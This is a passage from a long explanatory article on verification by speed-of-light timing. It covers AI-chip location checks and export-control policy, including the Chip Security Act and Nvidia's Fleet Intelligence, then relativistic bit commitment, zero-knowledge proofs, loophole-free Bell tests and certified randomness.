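Their program makes the many processors inside a GPU compete to update a shared counter. Each one repeatedly reads the counter, adds one to it, and records the number it read. Small physical differences affect which processor reaches the counter first, so the list of recorded numbers serves as a fingerprint of the chip.

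If a chip had only one fingerprint, a recording of it could answer in the chip's place, which would violate the freshness premise. The program therefore starts from a number, called a seed, that sets which parts of each processor take part in the race and how long they wait. A different seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the chip is sold, its maker would record its fingerprints for many random seeds. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of these seeds that it had never used before and compare the chip's answer with the record.

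Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud service. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. Eight of each ten runs served as the record and the other two as later checks. The recorded fingerprint most similar to a check came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

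These results show that the program can tell a couple of dozen chips apart. A register of millions would contain many more near matches. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether a fingerprint survives years of use, transport or changes in temperature, and nobody tried to imitate a GPU in the test. The method is secure only if nobody can work out a chip's fingerprint without the chip. Tee and Happel acknowledge that establishing this would take repeated rounds of attack and improvement.

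Timing is a more immediate difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an adversary who finished the calculation 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds. At the speed of light in a vacuum, that is enough time for signals to travel to and from a chip 4,350 kilometres further away. Keeping this error below 100 kilometres would require knowing the shortest possible running time to within about 0.02%.

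Distance-bounding protocols solve a similar problem by moving the slow calculation out of the timed part. This works because the device uses a key to link the two parts. A GPU without a key could provide its fingerprint after a fast exchange, but nothing would show that the same GPU had given the fast answers. A landmark could instead time a reply made with a key and use a fingerprint to confirm that the owner still had access to the GPU, but this would assume that the key and the GPU were in the same place.

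Recording the fingerprints also takes time. A daily check for five years would use up about 1,800 seeds. With eight runs for each seed, as in the test, every GPU would have to run the program for about 12 hours before its maker could sell it.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an adversary who defeats the known ones still has to worry about the next. This might deter cheating, but it depends on defenders staying ahead of adversaries. An adversary with a good enough model of the chip could defeat the fingerprint without breaking any physical law.

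### What CSET recommends

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed the alternatives: physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory management software, and several ways of locating chips electronically, including GPS. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

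Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. Timed replies can meet the accuracy criterion without locating a chip precisely, because an error of 200 kilometres is tolerable if the nearest forbidden country is 2,000 kilometres away.

Repeating a check helps because a chip can move after it replies. If a chip in Singapore answers hourly checks within 5 milliseconds, it cannot have gone to mainland China between them. Even from the edge of the 750-kilometre circle, an airliner would need more than three hours to get there and back, not counting the time needed to remove the chip from its server and reinstall it. This conclusion depends on the speed of aircraft as well as the speed of light.

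CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect. Timed replies found at least as many chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This is strong evidence if the underlying model is right, but a mistake in the model could affect all the scenarios. CSET describes the cost of a timed system as "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than Brass and Aarne's estimate of less than $1 million.

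CSET concludes that location checks would improve enforcement by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. Some smugglers might give up, although Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how many. CSET also warns that significant shortcomings limit the checks' value, and that policymakers have not considered these shortcomings carefully enough.

It therefore recommends using timed replies together with physical inspections. The two have different weaknesses. A non-working replica of a server might fool an inspector, but it has no key to sign a challenge. An inspector can look for missing or opened hardware, which a landmark cannot detect.

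CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first. After a trial period, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, could require the best ones. CSET wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. It also wants an independent operator, certified by BIS, to run the landmarks, so that nobody with an interest in the result controls the clocks.

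### Chips that do not answer

A landmark that gets no reply cannot measure a round-trip time, so it cannot calculate any distance. The chip might be in a forbidden country, but it might also be switched off, broken, in a warehouse, or behind a firewall that blocks the landmark's messages. Some honest customers may keep their chips off the internet for security.

A chip's failure to reply can still be a useful lead if the owner has agreed to answer. Brass and Aarne suggest paying attention to chips that have never reported, chips that have stopped reporting, and chips whose usual reply time suddenly changes, although a new network route can also change the reply time.

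The value of a failed check as a lead depends on how often chips that have not been diverted also fail. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips, and none of the diverted chips pass.

| Honest chips that fail | Chips to investigate | Share of those that smugglers diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,980 | 34% |
| 10% | 10,900 | 9% |
| 50% | 50,500 | 2% |

In the first case, about one investigation in three would find a smuggled chip. In the last, investigators would find smuggled chips only about twice as often as if they chose chips at random. A hard bound with too few landmarks could produce this result, so adding landmarks would make a failed check more informative.

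Brass and Aarne compare location checks with the registers that mobile networks use to refuse service to stolen phones. But an AI chip can keep computing without contacting anyone, whereas a phone is of little use without a network and has to identify itself to connect to one.

Designers could change this by making a chip slow down or stop when nobody has verified its location, an idea that Brass and Aarne call region locking. A smuggler who didn't answer location checks would then lose some or all of the chip's performance. But a fault in the landmarks could also shut down a legitimate data centre, and the lock would have to withstand the same physical attacks as the key.

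### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced a location tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out computing power on AI chips) outside the United States. According to Nvidia, the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

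Fleet Intelligence combines communication delays with other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) notes that it is free for customers. Its use on many GPUs shows that software can collect location evidence from chips already in service.

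Nvidia's announcement does not show how well the tool resists a dishonest owner. It gives neither a maximum reply time nor an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool sets hard or calibrated bounds. The tool covers only the chips of customers who run the software, and an estimated more than four times as many chips were smuggled into China in two years. The new rule will bring in more customers, but it applies to neoclouds, not to every foreign buyer.

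Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the chips. CSET's proposal for an independent operator would address this conflict. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a Bloomberg report that describes the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia made the announcement as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress about chips that had reached China.

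### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the House version of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. The Senate version, introduced the same month, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips.

Later versions are more flexible and allow more time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Huizenga proposed adding a further revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defence bill.

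Under the June text, every controlled chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism". This could be a series of inspections, a signed assurance from a reliable company that keeps control of the chips, timed replies to a trusted landmark, or another method the Secretary finds convincing. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

The Secretary would have 210 days to report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to bring them into force. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the requirement could start as late as the end of December 2027. The Secretary would also have to study possible improvements, including how much it would cost to defeat each method on a large scale.

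The final rule could require companies to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. This wording suits the narrower test described above because a company would not have to prove exactly where a chip was. It would also eventually have to report a chip that stopped responding, even though a lack of response proves nothing about the chip's location.

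The text does not direct the Secretary to require hardware changes, or features such as a kill switch that could disable a chip. This makes the law quicker and cheaper to apply, but the checks may have to rely on whatever protection existing chips give their keys. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they placed too great a burden on American companies and certain other conditions were met.

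In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a member of the public without legal experience, objects that requiring "periodic" inspections does not ensure that they will be unexpected, and that an inspection the owner can predict shows only where the chips were that day. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long.

Whether the Chip Security Act becomes law now depends on the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that legislators were trying to add the act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly supported the chip measures for the first time on 3 December.

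According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his approval was the last the plan needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and the text of the defence package was due within days. As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act had not become law, and its final wording could still differ from the June version.

### The dispute over tracking

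Location checks could be useful without catching every smuggler. BIS has few staff for the number of chips it has to track, and the checks could help it decide where to look first. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. Defeating the checks would also cost smugglers money and risk leaving evidence.

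The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would allow more exports. Without them, officials must either refuse sales to countries where smugglers operate or accept that some chips will go missing. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar point, but caution that governments would need very high confidence in the technology before relaxing existing controls.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite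 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than a private conversation, and it makes the claim that tracking is infeasible harder to defend. Calling tracking "untested" is still partly fair, because a system that works on 100,000 chips whose owners cooperate can fail against a few owners determined to cheat. Only tests by people trying to defeat the system would show how likely that is.

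Tech Policy Press objects that tracking chips in real time would need vast infrastructure and international cooperation that does not exist. The June text would not require continuous tracking, and occasional replies from chips need far less equipment. But regulators would still need landmarks in or near many countries, and some of these restrict sending data abroad. The text leaves the Secretary to work out how the rules would apply there.

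Privacy depends mostly on who keeps the records, since a timed reply reveals little more than the region a chip is in. The Center for AI Safety says companies would hold the location data and inform the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text would let the government collect more, because the Secretary could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip and could require a report when a check merely failed.

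Foreign customers may also worry that a location check is the first step towards remote control. Some opponents compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety replies that signing a landmark's challenge gives nobody access to the customer's data. The signature itself gives no such access, but customers would also have to trust the software that makes it.

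The June text offers them limited reassurance about kill switches, because it does not forbid the Secretary from requiring such switches. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve trust in American technology, and whether technical controls can replace institutional enforcement. CSET's recommendation partly answers the second question, since it relies on inspectors to follow up on the landmarks' results.

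## Isolating two parties by distance

The speed of light can be used to show that two parties did not confer, just as it can be used to show that a device is close. A party is isolated during a stated interval if no information enters or leaves it. Walls and guards can isolate a party for days, as long as they work. Distance isolates two parties from each other for much less time, only as long as light takes to travel between them, but it needs no barrier because no message can arrive sooner.

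Suppose a verifier has two stations a distance D apart. Station 1 asks a question at time t₁, and station 2 receives an answer to a different question at time t₂. News of the first question takes at least D/c to reach station 2. If

t₂ − t₁ < D/c,

the answer at station 2 cannot depend on the question at station 1. The verifier makes the same check in the other direction. The time D/c is the isolation window.

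| Distance between stations | Isolation window |
|---|---|
| 30 m | 100 nanoseconds |
| 1 km | 3.3 microseconds |
| 100 km | 0.33 milliseconds |
| 12,742 km, straight through the Earth | 42.5 milliseconds |

The last row gives the longest window available between two places on Earth. Signals sent by cable or radio have to go around the planet, which takes longer, but neutrinos go straight through, so a hard bound has to allow for them. Isolating two parties for seconds or longer would require barriers or a distance greater than the Earth's diameter.

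Unlike the distance bound, this argument does not need the identity premise. Nobody at station 2 could have known the first question, regardless of who answered there, how many helpers they had or whether somebody copied a key.

### Why a commitment needs two places

Bit commitment, the step that acts as a sealed envelope in Brands and Chaum's protocol, is the best-studied use of such short windows. Two companies could use it to exchange bids. A commitment must be hiding, so that the verifier learns nothing about the bit before the prover reveals it, and binding, so that the prover cannot change the bit in the meantime.

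Ordinary messages between two parties cannot both keep a committed bit secret and prevent the prover from changing it without a further assumption. If the messages are equally consistent with 0 and 1, a prover with enough computing power can find a valid way to reveal either. Using a hash makes that search impractically slow, but not impossible.

Cryptographers hoped for a while that quantum messages would do better. In one simple scheme, the prover commits to 0 by sending a photon in the state |0⟩ or |1⟩, chosen at random, and to 1 by sending |+⟩ or |−⟩. The verifier cannot tell the two cases apart. Later the prover names the state, and the verifier measures the photon to check.

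To cheat, the prover makes a Bell pair, sends one half and keeps the other. It chooses which bit to reveal only at the end, measuring its half in the first basis to reveal 0 or in the diagonal basis to reveal 1. The two halves of this pair give equal results in both bases, so the prover always names the right state.

In 1997 Dominic Mayers, and independently Hoi-Kwong Lo and H. F. Chau, proved that every such scheme has the same flaw. Let the prover postpone all its random choices and measurements, so that the joint state of both parties after the commitment is |ψ₀⟩ or |ψ₁⟩. If the scheme is perfectly hiding, the verifier's reduced state is the same in both cases. Two joint states with the same reduced state on one side differ only by an operation U on the other side:

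|ψ₁⟩ = (U ⊗ I)|ψ₀⟩.

The prover can therefore commit to 0 and later apply U to turn it into a commitment to 1. *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions* (2026) states that any scheme that hides the bit well enough lets the prover break the binding.

To apply U, the prover must have everything it holds in one place or have time to bring it together. If its agents are in Geneva and Bern, it may not have enough time. Adrian Kent used this constraint in 1999 to design the first commitment that relies on the speed-of-light limit.

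### A commitment at two sites

The simplest version needs no quantum equipment. The idea of splitting the prover into two parties dates from 1988, and *Practical relativistic bit commitment* (Lunghi and Kaniewski, 2014) revisits a scheme of this kind.

1. The prover's two agents agree on a secret random string a of n bits. One goes to each station.
2. To start the commitment, station 1 sends agent 1 a random n-bit string x. Agent 1 immediately returns y = a to commit to 0, or y = a ⊕ x to commit to 1.
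3. To reveal, agent 2 gives station 2 the bit and the string a. Station 2 must receive them less than D/c after station 1 sent x.
4. The stations compare their records and check that y fits.

For example, let a be 0110 and x be 1011. Agent 1 replies 0110 to commit to 0 and 1101 to commit to 1. Because a is random and secret, either reply looks random to station 1, and no amount of computing can extract the bit from it.

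Now suppose the agents want to decide later. Agent 2 prepares a string a₀ to send if it wants to reveal 0, and a₁ in case it wants to reveal 1. Both work only if a₀ = y and a₁ = y ⊕ x, which means that a₀ ⊕ a₁ = x. Agent 2 does not know x yet, and whichever two strings it prepares, this is true for only one of the 2ⁿ possible values of x. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of successfully revealing 0 and 1, then

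p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1 + 2⁻ⁿ.

Honest agents who commit to the result of a coin flip can reveal 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so these two probabilities sum to 1. Cheating adds only 2⁻ⁿ to this sum, which is 1/16 for four bits and negligible for 128. Agents that share entanglement gain slightly more, but their advantage also shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The scheme's weakness is that the commitment is very brief. With stations 7 kilometres apart, the prover has to reveal within 23.3 microseconds, and the commitment can't last longer than 42.5 milliseconds anywhere on Earth. An earlier quantum scheme, in which the prover commits at a midpoint and reveals at both ends, can last half as long, about 21 milliseconds.

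Some tasks need only one isolation window. For example, Kent also showed how two parties who distrust each other can toss a coin. Each party sends an agent to each site. Within the window, the first party's agent hands over a random bit at one site, and the second party's agent does the same at the other. Neither bit can depend on the other, so neither party can bias the result, bit 1 ⊕ bit 2, which the agents at both sites can work out a moment later.

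### A 24-hour commitment

To make a commitment last, agent 2 can commit to the string a instead of revealing it. Call the first secret string a₁. Station 2 sends a new random string x₂, and agent 2 replies

y₂ = (x₂ · a₁) ⊕ a₂,

where a₂ is another secret string that the agents agreed on beforehand, and the dot is a kind of multiplication for n-bit strings. Agent 1 then commits to a₂ in the same way, using a₃, and the two sites keep alternating. At the end, one agent reveals the bit and the last secret string. The verifier works backwards through all the answers to check that they fit.

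The first experiment with this method, between Geneva and Bern, used stations 131 kilometres apart and six rounds, and lasted 2 milliseconds. The proof available at the time did not allow many more rounds. It limited a cheat's chance of success to about

2^(−n/2^(m−1)),

where m is the number of rounds after the first, so each extra round required strings twice as long. Chakraborty, Chailloux and Leverrier (2015), in *Arbitrarily long relativistic bit commitment*, and independently Serge Fehr and Max Fillinger, then found proofs in which the chance grows only in proportion to m. Chakraborty and colleagues' limit is m · 2^((3−n)/2).

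The new proofs made a day-long commitment practical without any change to the protocol. In *24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment*, Verbanis, Martin and colleagues (2016) carried one out using two sites 7.0 kilometres apart in and around Geneva. Each round followed this timetable.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 µs | Station 1 sends a question |
| 3 µs | Deadline for agent 1's answer |
| 17 µs | Station 2 sends the next question |
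| 20 µs | Deadline for agent 2's answer |
| 23.3 µs | News of station 1's question could first reach station 2 |

The commitment took about five billion rounds with 128-bit strings. By the formula above, the chance of successful cheating is 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one in a billion.

The agents could have talked on the telephone for the whole 24 hours, and the commitment would still have held. Agent 2 cannot know the question that station 1 asked at time zero until 23.3 microseconds, and its own answer was due at 20 microseconds. Each agent can know everything that happened at the other site more than 23.3 microseconds ago, but any answer that could break the commitment would require more recent information. The same arrangement would not stop one agent from telling the other a secret, or from sending it the solution to a problem that takes longer than a few microseconds to answer.

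A commitment is easier to carry out when the stations are further apart, because the rounds can be longer and fewer are needed. Verbanis and colleagues calculate what a commitment would require at two distances.

| Distance | Duration | Data | Cheats' chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 km | 24 hours | 162 GB | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 km | 1 year | 59,362 GB | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 km | 24 hours | 0.2 GB | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
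| 10,000 km | 1 year | 81 GB | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At 10,000 kilometres, the agents would have 20 milliseconds to answer, so one could be anywhere in a large part of the United States and the other in a large part of China. An ordinary computer took 72 hours to check the answers from the 24-hour commitment, although Verbanis and colleagues expect that a dedicated chip could do it in about an hour and a half.

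The security proof for these long chains assumes that cheating agents share no entanglement, so it relies on a limit on their equipment. The method is also fragile because all the messages must stay synchronised for as long as the commitment lasts. *Robust Relativistic Bit Commitment* (Chakraborty, Chailloux and Leverrier, 2016) makes the method tolerate network failures by giving each party a third agent.

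The verifier's clocks also need protection for the whole period. If a false GPS signal made station 2 run more than 3.3 microseconds late, agent 2 could learn the previous question before answering its own. As in position verification, the stations could synchronise their clocks beforehand instead of relying on GPS. The 10,000-kilometre plan has a margin of one millisecond, which allows the clocks to drift by about one part in 10⁸ over a day, or three parts in 10¹¹ over a year, and commercially available clocks are that stable.

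### Proofs from provers who cannot confer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without helping the verifier find out why. A customer could use one to show a cash machine that they know a secret, without giving the machine anything a thief could reuse. Cryptographers believe that, with a single prover, such proofs need a computational assumption for the hardest useful statements. The researchers who split the committing party in 1988 also showed that this assumption is unnecessary with two provers who cannot talk to each other. In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020), Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues compare this to police questioning suspects in separate rooms, where it is harder to keep a shared lie consistent.

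The usual test statement is about a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them. The provers claim to know how to colour every point with one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Checking a colouring is easy, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. A proof for this problem also covers any other statement whose solution is easy to check, because a computer can translate such statements into graphs.

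Alikhani and colleagues used a simplified form of a protocol from *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (Crépeau, Massenet and colleagues, 2019). The colours are the numbers 0, 1 and 2.

1. Before each round, the provers shuffle the three colours at random. They also split each point's colour into two labels that add up to it, counting 3 as 0. Each label on its own is random.
2. Each station names a line to its prover and asks for either the first or the second labels of the two points at its ends.
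3. In one round out of five, the stations name the same line but ask for different labels. They add the labels and check that the two colours differ.
4. In the other rounds, they ask for the same kind of label and name lines that share a point. They check that both provers give that point the same label.

If the provers could confer, they could invent two different colours for the ends of whichever line the stations named. Isolated provers have to fix their answers in advance, and if the graph has no valid colouring, any fixed set of answers fails at least one possible check. The stations see the colours of at most one line per round, and the colours are reshuffled each round, so the stations learn nothing that helps them colour the graph.

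The graph in the experiment had 588 points and 1,097 lines. A cheat may fail on only one of those lines, so the stations have to repeat the test many times. About half a million rounds reduce the cheats' chance of passing to e⁻¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in 10⁴³.

Alikhani and colleagues ran the protocol at two distances. With the stations in buildings 390 metres apart, the window was 1.3 microseconds. Each round took 840 nanoseconds, including an allowance for the GPS clocks' errors, and the whole proof took about two seconds. With the stations on tables 60 metres apart, an optical fibre synchronised them more precisely than GPS had. Each round took at most 192 of the available 200 nanoseconds, and the proof took about one second.

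To get that margin of eight nanoseconds, the team subtracted 112 nanoseconds for delays inside the stations' own electronics. Without that subtraction, the stations would have had to be about 90 metres apart. Subtracting these delays is safer than subtracting a prover's processing time, because the verifier can measure its own equipment, but the result then depends on that measurement.

The experiment also left open whether the protocol is secure against entangled provers. It may not be, because entangled provers can win some similar colouring games for graphs that have no valid colouring. A version with a third prover is provably secure against them, but it would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds for this graph, which would take about 67,000 years at one round per microsecond.

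Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, reduce this to a fraction of a second by building the proof from two-site commitments. In each round, prover 1 commits to the colours of all the points. Station 2 names one line, and prover 2 reveals the colours at its ends. If the two colours are the same, the provers can escape only by changing a commitment. The proof bounds their chance of doing this by

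1/2 + 1/√(2Q),

even with entanglement, where Q is the number of possible values for each of the random numbers that station 1 sends. With a large Q, provers whose colouring has a single bad line therefore fail each round with a probability of about 1/(2 × 1,097). Making their overall chance e⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 220,000 rounds.

The team ran these rounds in 0.22 seconds between two buildings 300 metres apart, on a graph of the same size. The slowest exchange took 880 of the available 1,000 nanoseconds, or 940 after allowing for the largest expected clock error. Weng and colleagues did not subtract hardware delays, and they warn that the one-sided corrections in the earlier experiment could let a prover manipulate delays and evade the speed-of-light limit. Their method needs more data, because prover 1 has to commit to 588 colours in every round. The whole proof used about 431 megabytes of random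 numbers.

"Unconditional" in the title has a narrower meaning than it seems, because the proof assumes a fixed colouring and calculates how well entangled provers can disguise its bad lines. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that entangled provers might follow a strategy that no fixed colouring describes. They argue that this lies outside the kind of proof they consider, but a verifier cannot force real cheats to start from a colouring.

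In *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (2025), Ma, Kon and colleagues adapt the less demanding protocol of Crépeau and colleagues for a bank. The customer's card is one prover and a computer at the bank is the other. The cash machine questions the card while a separate server questions the bank's computer. In a test at JPMorganChase's offices in Singapore, the stations were 40 metres apart, although 30 would have been enough. A proof of 600,000 rounds took about 1.4 seconds, of which the timed questions and answers took less than 0.04 seconds.

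Ma and colleagues assume that the provers share no entanglement, because a small card could not store entangled qubits for long. Better quantum memories could make this assumption false. They also prove that a modified version is secure against entangled provers, but it would need far too many rounds to be practical. The three-prover version that they tried in a laboratory would also need too many rounds. Even with a newer and better proof, it would run for well over a thousand years.

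Identification also depends on a computational assumption that the proof itself does not need, which is that the customer's graph is hard to colour. The graph is public, and anyone who finds a valid colouring can answer as the customer would. Alikhani and colleagues chose a type of graph for which the running time of known programs grows exponentially with the graph's size. If someone wrote a much faster program, the proof would still show that the graph has a colouring, but an answer would no longer show who was at the cash machine.

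### Bell experiments

Bell experiments apply isolation by distance more strictly than any of these protocols, because a single leaked bit could explain the result away. Two boxes each receive a random input, 0 or 1, and each gives an output of +1 or −1. The experimenters multiply the two outputs and average the product over many trials for each pair of inputs. They then calculate

S = E₀₀ + E₀₁ + E₁₀ − E₁₁,

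where E₀₁, for example, is the average when the first box receives 0 and the second receives 1.

Suppose each box carries a list of prepared answers, x₀ and x₁ for the first box and y₀ and y₁ for the second. In any one trial, S would be

x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁).

Since every answer is +1 or −1, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The average therefore cannot exceed 2, whatever answers the lists contain. Boxes that measure entangled particles can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. But two ordinary boxes could reach 4 if one received the other's input, so a value above 2 is evidence of entanglement only if the boxes could not communicate.

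John Bell published the original argument in 1964, but every experiment for the next half century left a loophole. In some, the boxes were close enough to exchange signals, while in others the detectors missed so many particles that the trials they recorded might not have been typical.

*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that closed both gaps at once. The boxes were electrons in diamonds, in laboratories 1,280 metres apart on the campus of Delft University of Technology. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cross that distance. Each side spent up to 480 nanoseconds generating a random bit and preparing the measurement selected by that bit, then 3.7 microseconds reading the electron. That left 90 nanoseconds to spare, while the estimated error in the distance and the clocks was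 at most 16 nanoseconds.

About six attempts in a billion entangled the electrons. A third laboratory between the other two detected light from both diamonds and signalled which attempts had worked. This signal was also spacelike separated from the random choices, so the choices could not influence which trials counted.

In 220 hours the team collected 245 trials and measured S = 2.42 ± 0.20. The analysis allowed for the possibility that the boxes stored information from all earlier trials, including what had happened at the other laboratory, just as the committing agents in Geneva could talk between rounds. Even with that memory, boxes without entanglement would have done this well with a probability of at most 3.9%.

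That is modest evidence by the standards of physics. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (Hensen, Kalb and colleagues, 2016) reports a second run, in which another 300 trials gave 2.35 ± 0.18. Combining the two runs lowered the probability to between 0.8% and 1.7%, depending on the method. Within three months of the first run, two other groups had also closed both gaps, using photons.

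### Certified randomness

A Bell experiment can also produce random numbers that nobody knew in advance. If isolated boxes reach an S above 2, prepared lists cannot explain their answers, so not even the manufacturer could have predicted all of them. The further S is above 2, the less anyone could have known about the answers in advance. The user can check this from the outputs and their timing, without having to trust a description of how the device works, as with an ordinary generator.

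*Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) reports 1,024 bits obtained in this way, which differ from perfectly random bits by at most one part in 10¹². By 2024 the method was reliable enough for a public randomness beacon, which regularly publishes random numbers for uses such as lotteries, audits and jury selection (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, 2024).

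The beacon's two measuring stations are about 110 metres apart, which gives a window of roughly 370 nanoseconds before light from one could reach the other. For each publication, the beacon runs 15 million trials in about a minute and discards the data if any trial breaks the timing rules. Most of the outputs are predictable, so the beacon first has to show that they contain at least 820 bits of unpredictability. It then condenses them into 512 nearly perfect bits. In its first 40 days, this worked in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and most of the failures came from software errors.

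Three organisations share the work, so none of them controls the result. The US standards agency NIST runs the Bell experiment, the University of Colorado processes the data, and an outside service supplies another random number for the last step. Each step goes into a public record whose entries contain hashes of earlier ones. Physics makes the outputs unpredictable, but protection against later changes to the record is computational, since it relies on the hashes.

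### Choices, clocks and leaks

Kavuri and colleagues write that, besides the light limit, their certificate requires inputs chosen independently of the measuring devices, accurate times and distances, and recording equipment that is secure and records data faithfully. Similar conditions apply to the commitments and the proofs.

If the boxes' inputs are known in advance, prepared answers can produce any S up to 4. A supplier that sold both the boxes and the random-number generators could arrange this. For their second run, Hensen and colleagues mixed the output of a quantum generator with bits derived from Twitter messages, which a supplier was unlikely to have foreseen. They point out that the Twitter bits alone would not have been enough, because those had been on the internet long before the trials and could have reached both laboratories. No experiment can rule out that some event in the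 distant past determined both the choices and the results, though it is hard to see how an adversary could use such an event.

As with the distance bound, the guarantee depends on accurate clocks and distances, but here an error can make the parties seem more isolated than they are. In the Delft experiment, an undetected error of more than 90 nanoseconds would have left time for a signal to travel between the parties.

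Some security proofs assume no-signalling in its full form, which is slightly stronger than the ban on faster-than-light signals because it covers comparisons between distant results as well as each result alone. This assumption excludes a hypothetical effect called jamming, in which a third party standing between two others could change whether their results matched without changing what either saw alone. The two could notice jamming only by bringing their results together, and by then light from the third party could have reached them, so no signal would have outrun light. *Jamming Extensions of Quantum Correlations Lead to Hidden Superluminal Signaling* (2026) shows that provers who could jam could break a three-prover bit commitment and reveal either bit almost at will. Quantum theory rules out jamming, by the same reasoning as the no-communication theorem, and nobody has observed it.

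The last condition is that the boxes must not leak their outputs after the window closes. A box with a hidden transmitter could produce perfectly random outputs, pass every test and broadcast the outputs a few microseconds later. The Bell test would not detect this, because it checks only how the outputs arose. A box with a memory could leak earlier outputs without a transmitter by encoding them in later ones.

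How much a leak matters depends on the use. The beacon publishes its numbers, usually within five and a half minutes of starting, so a leak would give somebody at most a short head start. A secret key, however, is compromised if it leaks at any later time. A commitment no longer hides the bit if an agent's secret strings leak before the prover reveals it, and a bank card is no longer secure once a thief has read the colouring stored in it. Distance cannot prevent these failures, because light can carry a secret out of the building in microseconds. The laboratory has to protect its secrets by other means, such as shielding, inspection and access control.

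## Isolating a computer from outside help

A verifier sometimes needs to know that a computer is working alone. An infected sensor might be getting its answers from an attacker's server, or a group of AI chips might secretly be part of a larger cluster. Timing a computer's answers can rule out distant helpers while it answers a question, but not nearby helpers or help that arrives between questions.

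### What a deadline excludes

Suppose the verifier is next to the machine and sends it a fresh challenge. The machine can forward the challenge to a helper at distance r and wait for the reply, which takes at least 2r/c. A helper 10 kilometres away therefore costs the machine at least 67 microseconds. If the answer is due within a time Δ, a helper is too far away to have seen the challenge and influenced the answer whenever

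2r/c > Δ.

This is the distance bound again, applied to everything that contributed to the answer. It holds however fast the helper's computer is.

The machine needs some time to work out the answer itself, and the deadline has to allow for this. A helper that needs time h can take over the work if

2r/c + h ≤ Δ.

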